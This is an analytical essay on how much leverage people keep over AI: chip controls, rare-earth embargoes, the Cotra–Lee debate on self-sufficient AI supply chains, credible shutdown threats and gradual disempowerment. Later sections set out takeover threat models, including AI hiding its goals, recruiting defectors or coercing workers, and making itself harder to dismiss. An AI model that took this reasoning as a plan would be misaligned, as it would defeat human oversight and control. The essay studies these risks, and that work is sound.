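Controls on new chips leave existing ones running. Suppose a government cuts off a country's supply, and a fifth of the chips still working there go out of service each year. Of every 100 chips, 80 are left after one year, 64 after two and 51 after three. Meanwhile, better software lets each remaining chip do more.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost for AI to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall and much faster than the average.

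Part of the 13-fold fall comes from cheaper chips, which a country that has been cut off cannot buy. Roodman and Bye report that AI has been getting cheaper six times as fast as computing power. This implies that computing power gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year, so everything else accounts for a roughly eightfold gain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of the yearly fall, ranging from about threefold, on one set of competition mathematics problems, to a thousandfold. Without cheaper chips, the threefold fall would be about twofold.

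The next table shows how much work of a fixed difficulty the remaining chips could do, with the amount before the cut-off set at 100:

| Years after the cut-off | Chips left | Work done if efficiency doubles each year | Work done if efficiency rises eightfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 160 | 640 |
| 2 | 64 | 256 | about 4,100 |
| 3 | 51 | 410 | about 26,000 |

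The retirement rate and the steady pace of efficiency gains are both assumptions. The eightfold figure probably overstates the gains, because prices also fall when AI companies accept lower profits. A country that has been cut off might also find fewer improvements, since finding them takes experiments, which require chips. But if a fifth of the chips are retired each year, a 25% annual efficiency gain is enough to make up for the loss.

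Retiring a fifth of chips each year gives them an average life of five years. According to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, companies typically assume five or six years in their accounts, although a chip may be competitive for the most demanding work for only one or two. The paper argues that the companies' assumption is too long, because newer chips do so much more with the same electricity that old ones stop being worth running. The price of renting an H100 fell from a peak of over $8 an hour to about $2.10 in December 2025. After a cut-off, owners would have no newer chips to switch to, so they would have good reason to keep the old ones until they broke.

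The stock could also shrink more slowly at first than the table suggests. AI compute has been growing so fast that only about 9% of it is more than two years old. If every chip lasted exactly five years, 91% of the stock would still be running three years after the cut-off, and most of it would fail in the fifth year.

A cut-off reduces a country's share of the world's chips much faster than it reduces the number it has. If the rest of the world's stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would be 36 times as large after three years. A country that started level but was cut off, and lost a fifth of its chips each year, would have 1.4% as many as the rest of the world. Supply control can therefore quickly decide who leads in AI, but it is a poor way to take away an ability someone already has.

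Slow pressure also gives the other side time to respond. IAPS cites the 1941 American oil embargo against Japan as an example of controlling a strategic resource. Japan had fuel stocks for perhaps two years when the embargo began, and it attacked Pearl Harbor within five months, well before it eventually ran short.

### Models that anyone can download

A country without the chips to train a model may be able to download one. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with a copy can run them without permission. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a home computer's graphics chip trailed the world's best models by a year or less. The comparison relied on benchmarks, which may overstate small models' abilities, but even a two-year gap would be short compared with the life of a chip.

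Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall them, and controlling chips only limits how many copies people can run at once. That limit still matters for a project that needs thousands of AI agents working together, but it matters little if the danger comes from what one person could do with one copy.

Governments could restrict the weights themselves. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required export licences for some models' weights and created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed most of the rule, including the category for model weights. Huang defended open models in his Senate testimony, saying they help researchers examine AI and make it safer.

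### Why the leading developers still need more chips

Each year, AI companies could repeat the previous year's work with far fewer chips, but their spending shows that they want to do much more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In 2025, IAPS found that Nvidia's flagship chip cost three times as much, after inflation, as its counterpart five years earlier because demand so far exceeded supply.

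IAPS disputes the argument that chip scarcity is an advantage because it forces developers to be efficient. If it were an advantage, IAPS says, governments would be taxing imports of AI chips and companies would be selling theirs, but both are buying as many as they can.

Leading companies benefit from efficiency gains too, so a company that wants the best model still needs as many new chips as its rivals. A government could seriously damage Anthropic or OpenAI by cutting off their supply of new chips for a year, even though their existing models would keep working.

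### What happened when China withheld rare earths

China has used its own chokepoint in rare earths, a group of metals that go into strong magnets, electronics and weapons. In 2010 it mined about 97% of the world's supply. That September, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, and shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months, although Beijing denied ordering an embargo. China also reduced its export quotas for all countries.

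Some rare earth prices rose more than tenfold by mid-2011. Manufacturers found ways to use less, Japan helped finance the Australian mining company Lynas, and the American company Molycorp restarted a mine at Mountain Pass, California. Prices then collapsed. Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015, the same year China dropped its quotas after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. China's share of mining eventually fell to about 70%, but it kept about 90% of refining, which was harder for others to replace.

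China's control of rare earths still gave it leverage in 2025. In April it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them, and within two months some carmakers had stopped production lines. In October it announced much broader controls, then suspended them for a year as part of a trade truce with the United States. The American government took a large stake in the company that now owns the Mountain Pass mine and agreed to buy its output for ten years.

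China's restrictions affected car factories within weeks because the factories use up magnets every day and keep few in stock. A data centre can keep using the chips it already has. If the two countries cut off each other's supplies, China could therefore do damage sooner than the United States, even if the American controls did more harm in the long run.

Rare earths also show that a chokepoint can last for 15 years after its owner first uses it. The 2010 episode clearly warned buyers, but private companies had little reason to pay for alternatives once Chinese supplies were cheap again. Chinese chipmakers are less likely to fail as Molycorp did, because their government has wanted a domestic chip industry since at least 2000 and is steering customers to them even when better American chips are for sale. But their technical task is much harder than reopening a mine.

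## When could AI systems run their own supply chain?

To escape human control over their supply chain, AI systems would have to replace people at every stage from the mine to the data centre. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, described the end point, a self-sufficient AI population. She defines this as a set of AI systems and supporting chips, power stations, factories and robots that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if everyone on Earth died.

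Cotra chose such a stark test because people use "artificial general intelligence" loosely. She told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, about a panel in New York whose moderator asked who expected that, by 2030, AI would be able to do everything humans can do. Seven or eight panellists raised their hands, but she didn't. Some of them may not have been thinking of AI that could also mine its own raw materials.

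The definition covers what AI systems actually run as well as what they can run. If AI could operate power stations but people still operated all of them, the AI population might not be self-sufficient. Cotra expects the gap between what AI can run and what it does run to close within a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate whatever they can.

### What machines would have to take over

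An AI population without people would first have to maintain the equipment it already had. Power stations, transformers and cooling systems wear out, and people currently make and fit the replacement parts. Chips wear out too, but if people vanished, the power supply would probably fail long before most chips did.

To grow, the AI population would also need new hardware. Cotra imagines robots mining high-purity quartz, making silicon wafers, etching them into chips with lithography machines, and building data centres and power stations. The AI systems could delay the need for new hardware by shrinking themselves so that more copies fit on the same chips, but she expects these gains to run out.

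Each of these stages needs supplies of its own. *The Silicon Leash*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger dnhkng, gives examples from chipmaking. A fab uses between 2 and 10 million gallons of ultrapure water a day and hundreds of speciality chemicals. Inside an EUV machine, a generator fires 50,000 droplets of tin a second, and a laser hits each one twice to produce EUV light. Robots would have to maintain all this, and they would need chips, motors and repairs themselves.

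### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, expects it to take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, his debate with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, he puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

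Both forecasts are personal judgements. Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and software work in parallel while AI becomes much more intelligent in general. Lee draws on his reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that move at four miles an hour, were bringing people lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but most places still don't have its robots, even though the hardware needed no breakthrough.

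Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. He and Cotra disagree mostly about how long the necessary physical changes would take after that.

### Hands or brains

Thousands of humanoid robots already exist, and Cotra suspects that their software limits them more than their bodies do. Lee thinks the bodies fall short too. The human hand is full of touch sensors and can move very precisely. A robot can learn to dance fairly easily, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force.

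Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, brought up an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. As she understands it, engineers don't even have sensors that could record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train robots. Others reply that self-driving cars use radar and lidar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes, and that robot hands could combine sensors in the same way.

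A test by the Californian company Figure supports Cotra. Its humanoids tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were new to them, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. The improvement came from training rather than better hands. But the robots still failed in 44% of trials, and folding a towel tolerates more error than working inside a lithography machine.

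Lee concedes that hands may not matter so much if robots become cheap and reliable. People could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs.

### Robots that wear out

Lee contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Nobody will buy a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn down. AgiBot, the Chinese company that ships the most humanoids, told Global Times that building a prototype, designing a product for mass production and maintaining it for years were "entirely separate challenges" (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

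Robot durability would matter even to a very intelligent AI population that didn't care about money. Suppose that building one robot takes six months of robot labour, including all the work from mining onwards. If robots last five years, the population spends a tenth of its labour replacing them. If they last one year, it spends half. If they last six months, it has no labour left to run power stations or make chips, and it shrinks as soon as anything goes wrong.

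Lee also suspects that steel and plastic may never match some abilities of living tissue, such as healing a cut. Aeroplanes outdo birds in many ways, but engineers can't build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch.

Cotra suggests that AI systems might skip humanoid robots altogether by directing laboratory work to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks that would take decades. Evidence about today's robots can't settle the question. The possibility of such machines is one reason Cotra's forecast is so much shorter than Lee's.

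### From thousands of robots to millions

The world installed about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 and forecasts over 50,000 for the year. Another 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Other counts differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists two for the first half of the year, one of 19,100 worldwide and another of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone.

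The research firm IDC (2026) forecast that shipments would pass 510,000 by 2030, which implies growth of about 79% a year from Counterpoint's figure of 50,000. The next table extends that pace and two faster ones:

| Growth in yearly shipments | Year they pass 10 million | Year they pass 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 79% a year, as IDC's forecast implies | 2036 | 2040 |
| 100% a year | 2034 | 2037 |
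| 210% a year, as Counterpoint expects for 2026 | 2031 | 2033 |

Few products grow this fast for so long, but even in the slowest row, production reaches 100 million robots a year decades before Lee's median date. Lee accepts that growth and falling cost become fairly predictable once companies are mass-producing a good robot, but he denies that today's humanoids are good enough to mark the start of that trend. He expects it to take another 10 to 20 years after the first adequate prototype before there are 100 million to a billion affordable, easily repaired robots.

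The robots' current uses support Lee's view. More than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or the production of training data, and another 19% served or guided visitors. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 machines. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that deal with the public in parks, shops and similar places.

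Still, Lee said in the debate that a rapid takeoff in the number of humanoids, even unimpressive ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments that triple in a year look like the start of such a takeoff. He would also want to see the robots become cheaper and easier to repair, which shipment figures don't measure.

### The jobs left over

Lee's other main reason for doubt is the variety of physical work. People cut timber, climb telephone poles to replace cables and wriggle through crawl spaces to connect them. A robot may be able to do 99% of such a job, but a person has to be on site for the remaining 1%. If the AI population needs something from a particular mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine.

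He expects companies to keep choosing specialised machines, such as an arm bolted to a factory floor, and to pay a person to bring the parts and fix the arm. These machines are cheaper and sturdier than humanoids, but they leave people with an essential role.

It is also hard to say where the AI supply chain ends. dnhkng points out that the companies that make photoresist, the light-sensitive film used in lithography, also sell to makers of cars and medical devices. If those customers disappeared, a supplier might close the product line instead of shrinking it to serve only AI chips. An AI population would therefore have to reorganise a great many suppliers before it could keep the chip industry running without the rest of the economy.

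Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn the remaining physical jobs together, much as language models learned many different tasks. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess with separate, specialised methods. Models trained on a very broad range of text later learned to code, hold conversations, write essays and answer history questions at about the same time.

One difficulty in training robots is that someone has to collect data on physical work, whereas the text used to train language models had already been written. Companies are now paying to collect this data, and some of the seemingly useless robots in the shipment figures are producing it. Results from the robotics company Figure suggest that this investment can be worthwhile.

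### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that aren't in any manual.

dnhkng bases a claim about leverage on this. A superintelligent AI would depend on human cooperation for at least 10 to 20 years, because force can't extract know-how from people who won't share it. The main evidence is a comparison of TSMC and Samsung, which buy the same lithography machines and, according to the essay, have similar research budgets. At the 3 nm generation, over 90% of TSMC's chips worked in 2025, against about half of Samsung's. Samsung had been trying to catch up since 2018 or 2019. The essay also notes that ASML needed 17 years and over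 €6 billion to develop EUV lithography, and that a new fab takes three to five years to build.

Cotra replies that companies can profit by automating what the Taiwanese specialists do, so they will train AI on that work while the specialists are still there. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Her first reply is the stronger one. Know-how can pass to others quickly when its owners cooperate. In dnhkng's own example, TSMC trained American engineers for its Arizona fab in 12 to 18 months. The people who know how to run a fab are already paid to cooperate with its owner. If AI learned from them while they worked there, they couldn't take the knowledge back, just as Vernon's foreign companies couldn't make local staff forget how to run a mine.

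Samsung has begun collecting such knowledge. *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026) reports that the company has built a platform that pools live data from its production lines, shares some of it with about 60 partners, mostly equipment suppliers, and feeds it into an AI model. Samsung aims to make fewer defective chips and speed up repairs. Sensor readings won't capture everything an experienced engineer notices, but the engineers' adjustments also show up in the data.

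Trial and error would be slower in a fab than in software, because a wafer takes months to process while a programmer can test a change in seconds. Engineers can measure the wafer after many of the steps, so an AI wouldn't have to wait months to learn from every attempt. But for faults that show up only in the finished chip, greater intelligence would reduce the number of attempts more than the time each one takes.

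The figure of 10 to 20 years therefore seems reasonable for an AI that starts with no help from the industry, but too long for one the industry has spent years training.

### Automation in the fabs

Cotra would like someone to map which parts of AI production people still do by hand. Reports from 2026 partly answer this for fabs. Machines already do much of the core production work, such as carrying wafers between tools. People still maintain the tools, supply parts and look after the building, according to ETNews' *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (2026) ("Samsung forms robot team to make chip plants unmanned").

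Samsung has set up a robotics team to automate this remaining work. It plans to choose outside partners by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and bring robots into its fabs from 2028. Preventive maintenance will probably come first (Wang, 2026, *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*). Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are also reportedly agreeing on common charging standards for fab robots (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*).

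Other chipmakers use robots mainly to look for faults, which is much easier than taking a machine apart to fix it. Two four-legged Spot robots at GlobalFoundries' plant in Singapore have walked about 900 kilometres and made over 90,000 inspections, completing 99% of their missions, according to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026). In 2027 GlobalFoundries will become the first chipmaker to test a humanoid robot. Intel's robot dogs patrol its fabs around the clock, looking for hot spots and other signs of trouble, as Robison, Unwin and Kovalchick describe in *From Reactive to Prescriptive*.

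Samsung hopes to run fully unmanned fabs by 2030. That would be soon enough to fit Cotra's forecast, though companies often miss such targets, and fabs are only one part of the supply chain.

In the debate, Lee doubted that replacing fab workers would be hugely profitable, since the owner would mostly save their salaries. A later dispute at Samsung is good evidence for the opposite view. In 2026, Samsung's workers threatened disruptive strikes and won a bonus equal to 10.5% of the company's operating profit in years when profits are high enough. On an expected profit of 300 trillion won, the bonus is about $21 billion, and Saleem estimates each memory worker's share at around $400,000 for this year. Workers who can stop a fab can bargain for a share of its profits, so an owner who no longer needed them would save far more than ordinary wages.

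Saleem presents the automation drive as Samsung's answer to the union, though the company had other reasons to automate and its rivals are automating too. The episode still follows Vernon's pattern. The workers had leverage because Samsung couldn't replace them, and using that leverage gave Samsung a stronger reason to find a way to replace them.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides automation into stages by what would happen to an industry if people stopped working in it. In farming, output would fall to zero, because tractors and combine harvesters need people to run them. She says the same has always been true of every major industry.

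An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines alone could produce something, however little. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people. It reaches *supremacy* when output would rise if people left, as in chess, where a human partner can now only make a computer play worse.

Cotra applies these terms to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, fabs, their equipment and power. She thinks research is very close to adequacy and could reach parity a couple of years later, then supremacy within another year. Recent progress in software fits her view. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says that AI can now often complete huge programming tasks if the results are easy to check, and that this speeds up AI research.

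Production lags well behind research. Cotra guesses that chip designers already use AI wherever they can, but a better design doesn't produce an EUV machine. She expects AI that has reached supremacy in research to learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. After that, she thinks automating production would mainly require putting AI in charge of enough sites and building enough robots. Lee's objections about repair and leftover jobs apply to that step, so rapid progress in AI research is only weak evidence against them.

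### Would anyone notice?

AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI system with long-term goals would be foolish to get rid of people before it had proved it could manage without them, because its future would then depend on skills it had never tested. Testing those skills would also warn people, since an AI system can hide its goals more easily than it can hide its own chip factory or power grid.

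One commenter replied that the post overstates the difficulties because it never seriously tries to solve them from the AI's point of view. Ordinary business also weakens the argument, because if companies run all the necessary tests themselves, an AI system would not need to arrange any in secret. Samsung, for example, plans to test whether robots can maintain a fab, and nobody will take that as a sign that an AI system is preparing to do without people.

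Cotra expects a period in which nobody can tell whether AI is self-sufficient. Robots would do most of the work, but people would still do odd jobs, and it would be unclear how hard those people were to replace.

### Needing hands but not consent

People can lose their leverage before AI becomes self-sufficient. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for important physical tasks. The table shows some stages along the way:

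| Stage | Who the AI population still needs | What a refusal to work would do |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Perhaps tens of millions of people, some with rare skills | Stop it, and some specialised groups could do serious damage alone |
| AI supplies the expertise | Many people who can follow instructions | Stop it if their possible replacements refuse too |
| Robots do nearly all physical work | A few thousand such people | Stop it unless some of them can be bought or forced |
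| Machines maintain the power supply and existing chips | People who make new chips | Stop its growth at once, then shut it down over several years |
| Adequacy in production | Nobody | Reduce its output, perhaps drastically |
| Supremacy in production | Nobody | Nothing |

The stages need not come in this order. Machines might reach the fourth stage before the third, because keeping a power station running is easier than making an advanced chip.

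The figure of tens of millions is Cotra's guess, and Lee agrees with it. They disagree about the third row. Cotra can imagine a few thousand people with cameras and earpieces being enough, with AI telling them what to do. Lee thinks the leftover jobs around the world would require far more people, probably tens of millions. He still expects AI to be able to run a society this way a decade or more before robots can replace people completely, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

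People could lose much of their leverage in the step from the first row to the second, even without any new robots. Samsung's workers could demand so much because the company couldn't replace them with untrained people. If an AI system could talk a newcomer through a repair, almost anyone willing to work could break the strike. Workers would then be like the interchangeable suppliers in Mohseni's model.

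Even then, people would have some protection if AI systems needed help from many of them. AI Impacts notes that persuading or enslaving everyone with the relevant skills, across many countries, would be much harder than winning over a small, selected group. The protection weakens as fewer people are needed. Cotra worries most about the point at which thousands or hundreds would be enough, because an AI system might then find all the help it needed among willing defectors and people it could coerce.

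The workers might not know they were making a choice. A technician who repairs a transformer does it for the wage and because the neighbourhood needs electricity. AI systems could benefit from the work of millions of such people without asking for their consent.

People can also keep leverage after AI systems become self-sufficient. At adequacy, AI systems could survive without people but might lose 99% of their output, so their independence, as the bargaining model defines it, would be barely above zero. They would still have good reason to pay for human work, unless they were patient enough to accept a long slump to be free of human control.

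Cotra's test also assumes that people have vanished. If they hadn't, controlling supplies would give them little leverage over a self-sufficient AI population, but they might still be able to reach the buildings that house its machines and cut the power.

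## Can owners still refuse when they depend on the AI they own?

An owner who can shut off an AI may still choose not to, because they need the work it does. People could then lose their leverage over AI while still owning all the chips, buildings and power lines it runs on.

### When a threat is worth carrying out

A threat to withhold something works only if the other side believes it. Such a threat is called credible if the owner would lose less by carrying it out than by giving way, because the other side then has good reason to believe it.

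Suppose an AI system, or the company that runs it, demands something that would do society 20 units of harm, such as an end to outside inspections. While AI does little of society's work, shutting the system down would do only 5 units of harm, so society refuses, and anyone who understands this won't bother to make the demand. Once AI does most of the work, a shutdown would do 60 units of harm. Both sides then know that giving in would do 40 units less harm than refusing, even though the off switch works as well as before. The largest demand worth granting has risen from 5 units of harm to 60.

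The other side can also make repeated demands. An owner who considers each one separately will give way every time. But four demands of 20 add up to 80, so an owner who expects all four should refuse the first if that would prevent the rest.

Owners can also make smaller threats. Switching off a quarter of the machines might mean a loss of only 15, which is less than 20. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear deterrence, pointed out that a threat can also leave something to chance. A dispute with a one-in-four risk of ending in a complete shutdown has an average loss of 60 × ¼ = 15, so an owner might credibly start one. The other side may also back down first if it would lose everything in a shutdown. But if hospitals, banks and the grid all run on AI and need one another, losing a quarter of the machines could do much more than a quarter of the damage.

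Governments have faced this problem with banks. On 15 September 2008 the United States let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt. The panic that followed was so severe that the Federal Reserve agreed the next day to lend $85 billion to AIG, a failing insurance company, though no law required it to. Similarly, the World Bank could have kept Chad's oil money frozen in 2006, but released it because of the possible consequences of refusing.

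### Dropping Claude

The American military learned in 2026 how hard it is to drop an AI supplier. Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, and the Pentagon came to rely on it alone. In January, American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked Palantir, a military contractor, whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called this a routine inquiry, but it alarmed Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research. Fortune (2026) quotes him on realising that the military was "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

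The two sides were also arguing over a contract. Anthropic wanted to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon and its contractors had six months to stop using Anthropic's products.

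Installing a different model takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on the old one takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Some staff put off switching, Air Force Times (2026) reported, and others went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, its system for analysing intelligence and choosing targets. The head of one security company said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

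The change went faster than that. By 10 September about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, Michael told reporters, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld the ban two weeks later, Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

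So the Pentagon was able to give up an AI model within about seven months, despite depending on it heavily. But it could turn to OpenAI, Google and xAI, and it never tried to do without AI altogether, which would have been much harder. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems, which offer AI chatbots but don't let staff build AI agents.

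A government can restrict an AI system more easily before people rely on it. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Fable 5 had been on general release for only three days, and customers could still use older models or other companies' models, so the order was far less disruptive than it would have been after a year of use. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards.

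Businesses are quickly becoming dependent on AI. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Spending is only a rough measure of dependence, since a company can spend a lot on something it could easily replace. The kind of work the AI does also matters. Claude wrote over 90% of the code that Anthropic added in September 2026, according to the company's securities filing. Anthropic is an extreme case, but any firm that stops writing its own code will find it harder to go back.

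The damage from losing widely used software is better documented for older programs than for AI. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying operations in hospitals. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that it cost the 500 largest American companies, not counting Microsoft, $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours, and people knew how to do the affected work without the crashed computers. A deliberate shutdown of AI might last much longer, and fewer people might remember how to do the work without it.

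### Why institutions look after people

People who don't own AI also have leverage, because workers can strike, taxpayers can resist and soldiers can disobey. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because they have depended on people to function. If AI takes over the work, people could lose this protection even if no AI system ever seizes anything or disobeys an order.

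Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people get it by working. Wages have made up around 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. If AI did most of the work, most of the income would no longer go to workers. Companies would then have less reason to make what workers want and more reason to serve whoever had the money.

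Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to avoid angering their families. Even a dictator needs police who will obey. A state that lived off taxes on AI companies and kept order with machines would need much less from its citizens.

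Elections and consumer choice would still exist, but the argument is that they work partly because of this dependence. Using one institution to repair another may also backfire. For example, if governments taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed. But they would then depend on governments that no longer relied on their taxes and could threaten to stop the payments.

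This outcome can happen even if nobody wants it. A company that insists on human approval for each decision may lose customers to one that lets AI decide, and a country that keeps AI out of its army may fear a neighbour that doesn't. Each can see where this is heading and still find that holding back alone would put it at too great a disadvantage.

### Is being needed what protects people?

Pensioners are a counterexample. Most of them no longer work, yet governments in rich democracies treat them generously, partly because so many of them vote. But their position may be less secure than it looks, because it may also depend on support from workers, who expect to retire one day and want the system to last. No country has yet tested whether voting rights protect people when hardly anyone works.

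Kulveit and colleagues offer oil states as a partial test. Governments funded by oil need less tax from their citizens and are often less answerable to them. In Chad, for example, the quality of government declined as oil money arrived. Norway is an exception, but it was a well-established democracy before it found oil.

The broader evidence is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) compared countries with their own past, going back to before many of them had oil, and found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that oil did hold back democracy, but only from about 1980. Before the nationalisations of the 1970s, foreign companies had received much of the profit. If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect depends on who receives the income as well as how much there is. If a state collected little tax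 from its AI companies, the companies rather than the state might become independent of its citizens.

Historians also disagree about why ordinary people won the vote. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000) argued that European elites extended it mainly because they feared revolution. On that view, people's ability to do damage protected them more than their work did. That protection would survive automation as long as a large crowd could still threaten a government, which is why Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI surveillance and automated police.

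A more basic objection is that AI systems that did what people wanted could warn people that they were losing influence and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each system can follow its instructions while the economy as a whole drifts away from what people want. For example, a company's AI may serve the company by lobbying against a law that would protect the company's customers. This reply is persuasive only if people can't agree on common rules. Countries have agreed to some rules that put each of them at a disadvantage, such as limits on nuclear tests, but usually only when they could check that others were complying.

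### Owners who no longer decide

Owners could lose control without losing ownership. Suppose a family owns a data-centre company. One AI system recommends which sites to build, another negotiates the contracts, and a third writes the reports the family uses to judge the results. The family signs everything and receives the dividends. It could overrule the AI systems, but it lost money the last few times it did, and it no longer knows enough to tell which recommendations are wrong.

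Shareholders have been in a similar position for about a century. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means wrote that ownership of large American companies had become scattered among thousands of people, none of whom held enough shares to direct the managers. By their count, managers effectively controlled 44% of the 200 largest nonfinancial companies. Berle and Means worried that managers would run these companies for their own benefit.

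Their fear turned out to be exaggerated. George Stigler and Claire Friedland (1983) reexamined data from the period and found that companies controlled by managers were about as profitable as other companies. Shareholders kept receiving dividends, and their shares grew enormously in value over the following decades. Owners can evidently do well for a long time without making any decisions.

The reasons managers behaved reasonably well may not apply to AI, however. Shareholders can vote to replace a manager, but this helps only if the replacement is different. If every capable AI system comes from the same two or three developers, a replacement may behave like the old one. Takeovers are another check on managers. Henry Manne argued in 1965 that badly run companies have low share prices, which encourages outsiders to buy them and replace the managers. But the outsiders have to notice that the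 company is badly run, and they may be relying on the same AI to judge this.

Companies also pay managers in shares, so that managers gain when the owners do. An AI system has no obvious use for shares, so its concern for the owners' interests would have to come from its training. But owners can test an AI in ways they could never test a chief executive, such as by putting a thousand copies in invented situations and reading a record of everything each one did. If those tests were reliable, an AI manager might be easier to supervise than a human one.

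Even an owner who notices a problem with an AI may decide to keep it in charge. Suppose a company run by people pays its owners 5% a year. An AI-run rival earns 12% but spends a third of that on things its owners never asked for, leaving them 8%. The rival's owners are still better off with the AI in charge. Michael Jensen and William Meckling (1976) used the term "agency costs" for what owners lose by having someone else run their business. Owners will tolerate high agency costs if the alternative is to earn less. The danger is that the AI might spend the money in ways that make it harder to dismiss later.

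### The case that owners stay in charge

Economists usually expect the owners of a scarce resource to get rich from it. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and in which computing power keeps growing. (Restrepo, an economist at Yale, discloses a seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Bottlenecks might include producing energy and food. Other work, which might include live performances and crafts, doesn't have to expand for growth to continue. In the model, AI eventually takes over all the bottlenecks, though people may keep some of the other work.

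From then on, a worker is worth at most the computing power it would take to replace them. Suppose everyone's skills together are equivalent to 100 units of computing power. If all work is of the bottleneck kind, labour's share of income is

100 ÷ (100 + computing power in machines).

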